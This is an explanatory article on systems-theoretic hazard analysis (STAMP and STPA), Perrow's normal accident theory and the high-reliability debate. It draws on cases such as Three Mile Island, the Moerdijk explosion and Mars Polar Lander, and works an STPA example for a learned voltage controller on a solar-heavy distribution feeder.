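# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for infrastructure with machine-learning components

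## What are normal accidents, and where does infrastructure use machine learning?

Engineers use hazard analysis to find the ways a system could cause serious harm before it does. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues developed. They based it on an accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), applies the same model to accidents that have already happened. Engineers have used these methods on power grids, industrial plants and cloud services. Some of those systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or rewards instead of writing it as rules.

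Normal accident theory is an older and more pessimistic account of why complex systems fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who named it, held that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however hard the people who run them try to prevent them.

### Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, and the reactor began to lose coolant. Pumps injected water at high pressure, as they should have. But the water level reading in one vessel, the pressurizer, rose while the pressure in the reactor core fell. The operators' training had taught them to worry about overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the injection. This reduced the cooling of the core, and more than half of it melted.

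Babcock and Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the accident on a single faulty valve and a crew that mishandled it. Perrow rejected that explanation in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Several pieces of equipment had failed, the design contained a major error, and the operators did what at least some experts had recommended months before. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device. The crew could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred alone.

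According to normal accident theory, nothing that people design and run is perfect, so they add alarms, backups and buffers. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that neither designers nor trainers anticipated. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if disturbances also spread quickly, it can bring down the whole system. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he thought them rare. A commentary from aviation safety, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, adds the fair correction that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and some event still has to trigger the accident.

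Many warnings preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the injection after the same kind of valve failed, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its operators found the fault before the core was damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also wrote a memo describing almost exactly the sequence that later unfolded, and it reached Babcock and Wilcox eleven months before the accident. Perrow did not attribute the inaction to negligence, because utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and the important ones could be identified only in hindsight. But the memo can also count against Perrow's view, because an engineer had anticipated the sequence, and a more systematic search might have found it and given it the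 right priority.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorted systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, leading to events that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. It increases when parts are close together or depend on a common supply, and when instruments show the state of a process only indirectly. Tight coupling is dependence so close that a change in one part quickly affects others. A tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, its steps run in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only slack is what designers built in.

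A dam is tightly coupled but linear, Perrow's word for the opposite of complex. If part of it gives way, the operators may be unable to stop what follows, but they will understand it. Chemical and nuclear plants are both tightly coupled and complex. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a failure can spread along a path that has little to do with the order of production.

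A power grid is harder to classify because it is tightly coupled in some ways and has slack in others. All the conventional generators on a synchronised network turn in step, so the sudden loss of one shows up within seconds in frequency measurements hundreds of miles away. Yet when demand is low, an operator can often swap one power station for another without any customer noticing.

A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once aircraft separation rules and narrow routes gave controllers time to correct mistakes.

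Perrow also saw a dilemma in controlling systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central authority, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. But in a complex system, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so they need authority too. Perrow doubted that any organisation could manage both at once, and concluded that society should abandon some of the most dangerous technologies or radically redesign them.

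### Chains of events, reliability and safety

Most safety engineering uses a simpler chain-of-events model, in which an accident is a sequence of events that each trigger the next. For example, a seal leaks, gas collects, and a spark ignites it. Engineers use fault trees to trace these chains back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis to work out what follows when each part fails.

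Dulac and colleagues list the remedies that follow from the model. Engineers can make each failure less likely, add redundancy so that a single failure does not lead to another, or put barriers between the events. These remedies worked well for fairly simple electromechanical equipment, but every safeguard also adds a part that can fail. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, which partly melted.

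Leveson's more basic complaint, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), is that the investigator chooses the chain of events. There is always an earlier event, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator stopped. The investigator also chooses how to link the events. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson gives seven explanations of what connects them, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, a mismatch between the beacon's label on the chart and in the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each explanation accounts for the sequence but would lead to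 a different repair.

Some accidents happen without any part failing. In Leveson's example, a computer at a chemical reactor in England controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer happened to receive a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst to the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

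The computer had met its specification, and an identical backup would have done the same thing. This is why Leveson separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will behave as its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. An engineer can test a valve and say how reliable it is, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to. Reliability and safety can even conflict. An operator who ignores a written procedure because following it would make things worse is, strictly speaking, unreliable, but may prevent an accident.

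Leveson borrows Perrow's term "system accident" for cases like the English reactor but changes its meaning. Perrow's system accidents begin with several small failures, while Leveson's can happen without any.

### Feedback control

A household thermostat illustrates most of the ideas in a control-based view of accidents. The thermostat is the controller, and the room and its heater are the controlled process, which the controller acts on. Switching the heater on or off is a control action. The thermometer supplies feedback, which is information about the process that returns to the controller. In a repeating loop, the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and switches the heater if the two differ by enough.

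The design also depends on a process model, which is the controller's set of assumptions about the process. Here the only assumption is that the temperature at the thermometer is the temperature of the room. A lamp under the thermostat makes this assumption false, and the room goes cold even though the thermometer, switch and heater all work. Delay causes a different problem, because a radiator keeps giving off heat after the boiler stops. A thermostat that switches the boiler off only at the target temperature will therefore overshoot it.

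Controllers can also act on other controllers, as a person does who turns the dial. STAMP extends this picture upwards to companies and regulators.

### Four jobs for learned components

Machine learning can enter such a loop at several points, and forecasting is the one furthest from the equipment. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, uses a learned model called Quartz Solar in its control room. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* says the model combines satellite images with weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and refines the prediction every minute. Staff use the prediction to decide how much generation to hold in reserve. The non-profit developer's announcement, Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), reports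 that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as its predecessors and halves large errors. The forecast does not control equipment directly, but a bad error can cause harm by leading staff to hold too little in reserve. This risk matters because solar was supplying 40% of the country's electricity at its record peak on 8 July 2025.

Other models estimate or classify the current state of the equipment, which makes them part of the feedback. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, describes this practice in general terms, without case histories. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) Some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that regulate a single process or production line, run lightweight models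 that classify readings and flag anomalies locally. Other models search plant-wide data for early signs of wear and alert the operators. The agencies warn that operators who rely on such a model may miss problems it fails to detect, and that its false alarms can distract them.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated machine-learning agents directly control the unit that strips acid gas from the plant's natural gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied them. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Yokogawa then connected the agents to the existing control system to keep that system's safety functions, and handed over control in three phases. The company reports that, in initial results,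 the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. These are a vendor's early figures from an installation still under detailed evaluation, and they measure efficiency and stability, so they provide little evidence about safety.

The fourth job is changing configurations, in which an agent alters the settings, rules or software by which other controllers work. This job has the least public evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions autonomously, and place them mainly in business networks, away from the plant floor. That separation may protect operations less than it appears to. For example, an agent might tighten a firewall rule to block traffic that seemed suspicious but was in fact the readings a control room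 receives from its substations. The operators would then lose their feedback even though no equipment had failed.

The definition of reliability presupposes a specification, which makes it an awkward fit for a learned component, whatever the component's job. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a component's specification is in effect its training data, and that no data set can cover every combination of inputs. According to the agencies' guidance, AI also usually makes the overall system more complex, and it can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. Complexity and coupling are Perrow's two dimensions, so if the agencies are right, adding a learned component tends to move a plant towards the complex, tightly coupled corner where Perrow expected system accidents.

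### Voltage and reactive power

Much of the work on learned control in power grids concerns voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a network. Equipment works properly only when voltage stays within a narrow band. On an alternating-current grid, motors, transformers and power lines store energy in their electric and magnetic fields for part of each cycle and return it a moment later. Engineers call this flow reactive power. It delivers no net energy, but it takes up capacity on the wires. Supplying reactive power at some point on the grid tends to raise the voltage there, and absorbing it tends to lower the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to manage it locally.

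They can do so by adjusting the voltage at a generator's terminals, switching banks of capacitors or reactors in and out, or moving the taps that set a transformer's ratio. On local grids, they can also use inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. *Topology-aware Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2025) describes learned controllers that adjust the reactive power of these devices.

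*Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes how a Japanese utility, Chubu Electric Power Grid, uses learned models to help control the voltage around Nagano, where solar power had made it fluctuate more. The old method fixed generator voltages in advance for the most severe conditions. Capacitors, reactors and transformer taps then had to make most of the adjustments, which risked wearing them out. The utility's engineers calculated the best settings for a year of past grid data and trained models to reproduce them. Since 16 May 2023, the models have used live data to produce settings for all of this equipment, including the generators. The utility says its operators control the voltage with the model's assistance, which puts the system somewhere between giving advice and the direct control used at Fadhili.

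## How does STAMP explain an accident?

A STAMP analysis of an accident begins with a safety constraint, whereas most accident reports begin with an event. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of a hazard. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings, leads to a loss such as a death or a blackout. Whether a part broke, a storm arrived, or working parts interacted badly, the analyst looks for the constraint that was violated and the reason it was not enforced.

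Constraints usually start general and become specific as engineers make design decisions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes this process for the English chemical reactor whose computer froze the controls at the wrong moment. The constraint on the whole plant was a maximum temperature. When the designers chose to cool the reactor with a condenser, they needed a second constraint, that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. When they put a computer in control of the catalyst and water valves, the programmers had to enforce that constraint, but their instructions for handling a fault left it out. The constraint also has to specify how much water must flow, because some was flowing when the reactor overheated.

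### Four conditions for control

To enforce a constraint, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Leveson takes these requirements from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 book on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a thermostat, the dial sets the goal, the switch acts on the heating, an assumption about the room serves as the model, and the thermometer measures the temperature. In STAMP, the goal is a safety constraint, and the process model covers how the variables should relate to one another, the process's current state, and how that state can change.

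If any of the four is missing, an accident can follow, sometimes without any part breaking. The English reactor's computer lacked the right goal. In 1987 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had no way to observe the bow doors from the wheelhouse, because they were out of sight and had no indicator light there. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. The captain assumed they were shut and left Zeebrugge. Water flooded the car deck, and 193 people died. At Three Mile Island the operators had an indicator for the relief valve, but its designers had wired it to show whether power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

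All four conditions failed together in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which Leveson analyses with STAMP in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators were restarting a reactor after a stop to replace its catalyst pellets, and they warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the pellets and produced gas. Liquid then rose too high in a connected vessel, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure climbed faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded even though every protective device had worked as designed. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

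The process model was wrong from the start because designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The automated control system had no instruction to stop the restart when temperature and pressure became unsafe, and the investigators did not explain why. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, and the operators' displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators judged that the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. They had manual trip switches, but they took the alarms for a normal part of starting up. Once the outlet had closed and the pressure was rising too fast for the relief valves, no action would have been effective.

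None of these systems had a learned component. Their controllers were people and conventional software.

### Levels of control

The Moerdijk operators look careless if the analysis leaves out the people above them. STAMP treats managers and regulators as controllers too, and calls the whole hierarchy of controllers and processes the control structure. Regulators set limits for companies, managers set them for operators, and operators supervise the automated controllers that run the equipment. Measurements, audits and incident reports should flow back up. Leveson draws one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. The two are linked because operators need to know what the designers assumed, and designers need to know when those assumptions stop being true.

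Shell's managers relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the training or information to do so. The operators wrote the restart instructions themselves, without the necessary experience, and no safety expert reviewed them. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. Dutch inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. An investigation that stopped at operator error would have left these problems uncorrected.

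This breadth makes STAMP hard to test. Somebody could always have enforced some constraint, so the model will fit any accident, and a good fit is no evidence for it. In 2004, Leveson hypothesised only that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. The analyst still chooses how far up the hierarchy to go, much as an investigator chooses where a chain of events begins. Leveson's account of Shell's management is partly inference, because the official report gives few of the reasons for the managers' decisions.

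### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson often uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as an example of an accident in which nothing broke. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had no data from the descent, so its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause, though the review board had little doubt about it.

The lander's descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or it might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs signalled contact with the ground. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could briefly trigger a sensor. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored that result without clearing it.

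At 40 metres the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The jolt had long passed, so every sensor looked healthy. Engine shutdown was now enabled, and the software cut the engines because it still had a stored touchdown signal. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers later tested the legs of a sister craft twice, and JPL found that both tests produced at least one false signal long enough to cause the shutdown. On that craft, an extra line of code removed the fault by clearing the stored signal at each reading.

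The constraint was that the engines must run until the lander reached the surface. The software could control the engines, and shutting them down would have been correct if the lander had already been on the ground. Its feedback did not distinguish a jolt from a landing, so from 1,500 metres onward its process model wrongly indicated that the lander had landed.

Leveson's claim that the legs and the software both met their requirements needs a qualification. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the use of touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that the engineers later raised to 40. The software specification included the neighbouring requirements but omitted this one. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the lander's, so whether it "failed" depends on which document is used to judge it. In a STAMP analysis, whether the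 software failed matters less than where the constraint was lost between the lander's requirements and the software's.

Even the original sentence did not mention false signals, although they were part of the reason for it. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor load steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions.

The engineers also communicated poorly. A leg test in 1997 had revealed the false signals, but nobody changed the requirements, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that nobody repeated the full leg test after correcting some wiring. Higher up, JPL had agreed to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Pathfinder mission, and it left most of the management to its contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. An outside panel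 estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the descent. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. The team had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing, but the software did not work as intended.

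### The case against Perrow

If accidents come from inadequate control, better control should prevent them. Dulac and colleagues use this reasoning against normal accident theory. They accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but they reject Perrow's claim that every attempt to make a complex, tightly coupled system safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely. In their view, this follows only if redundancy is the only remedy.

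*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, agrees with Perrow on redundancy itself. It gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had backup seals in its booster rockets. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

Dulac and colleagues argue that other remedies are cheaper and more effective. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, decouple parts, or shape connectors so that wires are harder to join wrongly. Air traffic control is their main example. Its designers spaced aircraft widely, divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and limited what passes between sectors and between phases. Different kinds of flight also have their own airspace.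 Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's classification of industries. They point out that he classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airlines had very low accident rates. He classed manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled, although refineries and chemical plants had many accidents. This comparison is limited evidence against Perrow because his claim concerned system accidents, which he thought rare, while an industry's accident rate counts accidents of every kind. He also classed chemical plants separately from other manufacturing, as complex and tightly coupled, so their poor record fits his theory.

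Perrow's classification has a more serious problem. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits that he may have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He gives the example of air traffic control, which "must" not be highly complex and tightly coupled if it has few accidents. A classification made that way cannot explain why some systems have more accidents than others.

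### The high-reliability school

A third group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, thought Perrow too pessimistic for a different reason. They studied organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the low number of accidents to habits such as paying close attention to small failures, having backup staff as well as backup equipment, and letting the people with the most direct knowledge decide in a crisis.

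Leveson and colleagues reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have plenty of slack, almost complete technical knowledge, and safety as a main purpose. Perrow would therefore have expected their good records. Also, a study that picks only organisations with good records cannot show that their habits produced those records.

The reply also bears on Perrow's dilemma about whether authority should be central or local. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, and this is almost always safe because the sky around the carrier is nearly empty. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot cannot see all the traffic, so the people who design the procedures and runways have to make that local decision safe in advance. Leveson and colleagues' argument is harder to apply to electricity grids,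 where a disturbance can spread within seconds, and their detailed examples are carriers and air traffic control.

### What remains of Perrow's claim

Perrow considered remedies other than redundancy. He recognised that spacing rules had loosened the coupling in air traffic control, and he accepted radical redesign as an alternative to abandoning a technology. Dulac and colleagues concede that his two dimensions point to a remedy, building simpler and more loosely coupled systems. The disagreement is about how often anyone can or will build them. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that such designs are often less efficient. Wider spacing between aircraft, for example, can mean fewer flights.

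The lifeboat argument is sound but incomplete, because a lifeboat is also part of the system. At Moerdijk, the device that protected the flare trapped the gas in the reactor. Safeguards also need upkeep. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, caused the worst industrial accident in history. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance and economic pressure had weakened them, and its refrigeration was switched off.

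Perrow's point about unforeseeable interactions also remains partly valid. Leveson wrote in 2004 that engineers were building systems whose interactions nobody could thoroughly anticipate. STPA partly avoids this problem because an analyst can name a state to avoid without knowing every way the system could reach it. For example, an analyst could require that the engines keep running until touchdown without foreseeing a jolt in the landing legs. But the programmers who implemented that requirement could not protect against a false signal they did not know about.

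Organisations are the harder problem. JPL's experts foresaw the fault that probably destroyed the lander but accepted a mistaken assurance about it. A STAMP analyst would treat this as inadequate feedback from a contractor, which a manager can fix. However, the analysis cannot supply the money or authority to fix it, and Dulac and colleagues regard how much risk to accept as a moral and political question that engineers cannot settle alone. If organisations keep choosing speed and economy over slack, the accidents Perrow described will continue because of those choices, not because the technology makes them inevitable.

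## How is an STPA carried out?

STPA applies the control model before an accident happens. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work down to the commands, readings and design decisions that could cause them. The standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). John Thomas, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote its chapter on the basic method and has also defined two of the steps more strictly.

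An STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A loss scenario explains why a controller would give such a command, or why a safe command would have no effect. Analysts can return to an earlier step whenever they find something new in a later one.

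An invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, can illustrate all four steps. A distribution feeder is a line that takes power from a substation to the homes and businesses of one district. In the example, many roofs on the feeder have solar panels. A learned controller, trained on the feeder's past data, receives customers' voltage readings. It commands the panels' inverters to inject reactive power, which raises the voltage, or to absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

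### Step 1: losses and hazards

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest asking each group of stakeholders what it values and then turning the answer round. A utility wants to supply electricity, for instance, so one loss is the loss of that supply. For the feeder, the first step could produce this list:

- L-1: Injury to people
- L-2: Damage to equipment belonging to customers or the utility
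- L-3: Loss of electricity supply
- H-1: Customer voltage is outside 0.95 to 1.05 per unit [L-1, L-2, L-3]

"Per unit" means a fraction of a reference value, here the normal voltage, so the limits are 5% below and 5% above normal. The brackets list the losses the hazard can lead to. High voltage can burn out appliances or start a fire, low voltage can stall motors, and protective equipment may cut off the supply in either case.

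Every later step of the analysis depends on how the hazards are worded. A hazard must describe a state of the whole system, and designers must be able to influence it. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a town, but they can control whether the plant releases any, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

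"Inverter failure" would be a poor hazard for the feeder because it names one possible cause, and an analyst who started there could easily miss voltage problems that occur while every inverter is working. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. They suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

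Each hazard then becomes a safety constraint when the analyst inverts it:

- SC-1: Customer voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit [H-1]
- SC-2: If customer voltage leaves that range, the system must detect this and bring it back within a set time [H-1]

Neither constraint specifies inverters or learned control. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution this early can hide better ones. On some feeders, for example, a thicker cable might be enough, without a new controller.

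### Step 2: the control structure

The analyst next draws a diagram of the controllers and the processes they control, with authority running from top to bottom. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. On the feeder, the utility's control room is at the top and can switch the learned controller on or off. The learned controller sends orders to the inverters, which act on the feeder's voltage. The feedback consists of voltage readings, switch positions and reports from the inverters.

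Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback from each controller's responsibilities. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic braking system, which has no learned component. One of its jobs is to pulse the brakes during a skid. It therefore needs to know when the aircraft is skidding, and so it needs the speed of the wheels. The same reasoning for the feeder controller gives:

| Responsibility | What the controller must know | Feedback it needs |
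|---|---|---|
| Correct a voltage that is out of range | The present customer voltage | Meter readings, each with the time of measurement |
| Choose the size of each order | How strongly reactive power moves the voltage on the present wiring | Positions of the feeder's switches |
| Notice when an order has not worked | What the inverters are doing | Reactive power output of each inverter |

If the utility's meters send voltages without times, the analyst has found a flaw before examining a single command.

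The diagram shows which commands and readings the design allows for, whether or not anyone obeys the commands or the readings arrive. Later steps deal with those possibilities. The diagram maps functions and usually leaves out physical relationships, such as how close two parts are. This omission needs some care on a power grid, where one inverter can change the voltage at a neighbour's house through shared wires, with no message passing between them. In the feeder example, the wiring enters the analysis only because someone listed it among the things the controller must know.

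Large systems need a coarse diagram first. An analyst can draw several hundred inverters as one box and split it later if the differences between them matter. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a shorter manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, recommends adding detail only where it serves the purpose of the analysis. Leveson and Thomas wait until the fourth step to add sensors and the actuators that carry out commands, but Berger found it impractical to redraw the diagram that late.

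### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with automatic braking:

1. The controller does not give the command when safety requires it, as when the brakes stay off after landing.
2. The controller gives the command when it is hazardous, as when the brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, as when braking begins too long after touchdown.
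4. The controller stops the command too soon or continues it for too long, as when braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The second type includes commands of the wrong size or in the wrong direction, such as braking too gently or on one side only. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration.

An unsafe control action is written in five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context, and the hazard that may result. The context should describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. For example, an analyst should write "The controller brakes during takeoff" rather than "The controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing." The mistaken belief is only one possible reason for braking, and reasons belong to the fourth step. An analyst who included it in the context would overlook the others.

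Analysts also ignore existing safeguards at this stage. For example, pilots can brake by hand if the automatic system does nothing, but analysts still list its inaction. The safeguard might not work, and nobody would intentionally design the automatic system to do nothing.

### Thomas's definition and context tables

An analyst who thinks up contexts one at a time is likely to miss some. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, offered a more systematic procedure. It defines a hazardous control action as a set of four elements, (S, T, CA, C):

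- S is the source, meaning the controller that can issue the command.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- C is the context.

Thomas's example is a controller for train doors. The combination (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving) is hazardous because it leads to a listed hazard, the doors opening when the train is not at a platform. T has only two values here, and Thomas handles early and late commands in extra columns. Stopping a command counts as a separate command, so "stop opening the doors" gets its own analysis. The four types listed above cover the same cases but arrange them differently.

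A context consists of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with a value, such as "train motion: stopped". The variables come mainly from the hazards. Once the analyst has listed the variables and their possible values, a computer can generate a context table with one row for each combination. Engineers then judge each row. For example, opening the doors of a stopped train that is not at a platform is hazardous if there is no emergency. In an emergency, opening them is correct, but opening them late is hazardous.

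Analysts must divide continuous quantities into a few bands that together cover every possibility. In a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Thomas points out that "open" and "closed" leave out a partly open door, though they seem at first to cover every state.

The feeder has three variables. Customer voltage can be below 0.95, from 0.95 to 1.05, or above 1.05. The latest reading can be fresh or stale. The wiring is familiar if the training data included the current switch arrangement, and changed otherwise. These variables give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. Each of the two control actions, injecting and absorbing, can be unsafe in four ways, so the analyst has 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 cells to judge.

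Many cells have the same answer. Thomas merges such rows by writing "doesn't matter" under a variable that does not affect the verdict. For orders to inject reactive power, the feeder's table shrinks to three rows:

| True customer voltage | Order given | Order withheld | Order mistimed | Order held for the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | Hazardous if too small, or large enough to pass 1.05 | Hazardous | Hazardous if late | Hazardous if it ends too soon |
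| 0.95 to 1.05 | Hazardous if large enough to pass 1.05 | Not hazardous | Hazardous if it answers a dip that is already over | Hazardous if it ends too soon or lasts too long |
| Above 1.05 | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Hazardous | Hazardous if it continues |

Each cell here stands for four of the original 96, one for each pairing of reading and wiring. The results for commands to absorb are the mirror image of these. In the top and bottom rows the voltage is already out of range, so the hazard exists whatever the controller does. In these cases, the *Primer* has the analyst judge whether the command would keep the system in the hazard or help it return to safety.

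The other two variables still matter after the rows are merged. The wiring determines how large an order has to be before it is hazardous, and the age of the reading determines whether the controller can work out that threshold.

### One cell worked through

Suppose that customer voltage is within range, the wiring is familiar and the latest reading is stale. The controller orders an injection. A standard approximation gives the change in voltage:

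ΔV ≈ RΔP + XΔQ

ΔP is the change in real power, the kind that does useful work, and ΔQ is the change in reactive power. R and X are the resistance and reactance of the wires, which determine how strongly each kind of power affects the voltage. All quantities are per unit, and injections are positive.

The true voltage is 1.04, but the stale reading is 0.97. The controller's target is 1.00, so it calculates that the voltage must rise by 0.03. Real power does not change, so the first term is zero. With X = 0.10, the required injection is 0.3, because 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03. The injection does raise the voltage by 0.03, but from 1.04 to 1.07, which is over the limit. At 1.04, the voltage could rise by only 0.01 before reaching the limit, so any injection above 0.1 is hazardous.

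The analyst can now write the cell in full:

- UCA-1: The feeder controller orders an injection large enough to take the voltage past 1.05 when customer voltage is within range, the latest reading is stale and the wiring is familiar [H-1]

The staleness of the reading is a fact and can appear in the context. The controller's belief that the voltage is 0.97 has to wait for the fourth step. Inverting the entry gives a constraint on this one controller:

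- C-1: The feeder controller must not order an injection large enough to take customer voltage past 1.05 [UCA-1]

### Checking for contradictions

The formal definition also lets a computer check whether the constraints can all hold together. Thomas uses three functions. HP is true if providing a command in a context causes a hazard, HNP is true if not providing it does, and R is true if the controller is required to provide it. Safe requirements have to satisfy two rules for every hazard, controller, command and context:

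- HP ⇒ not R: if giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it.
- HNP ⇒ R: if withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must give it.

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no requirement can satisfy both rules, and the design has a flaw. Fire on a moving train may be such a case, since passengers could fall out if the doors open and be trapped if they stay shut. The software can flag the conflict but cannot resolve it. Thomas suggests a remedy outside the door controller, such as giving passengers a way to escape into the next carriage. A similar check finds commands that the system needs for normal operation but that cause a hazard.

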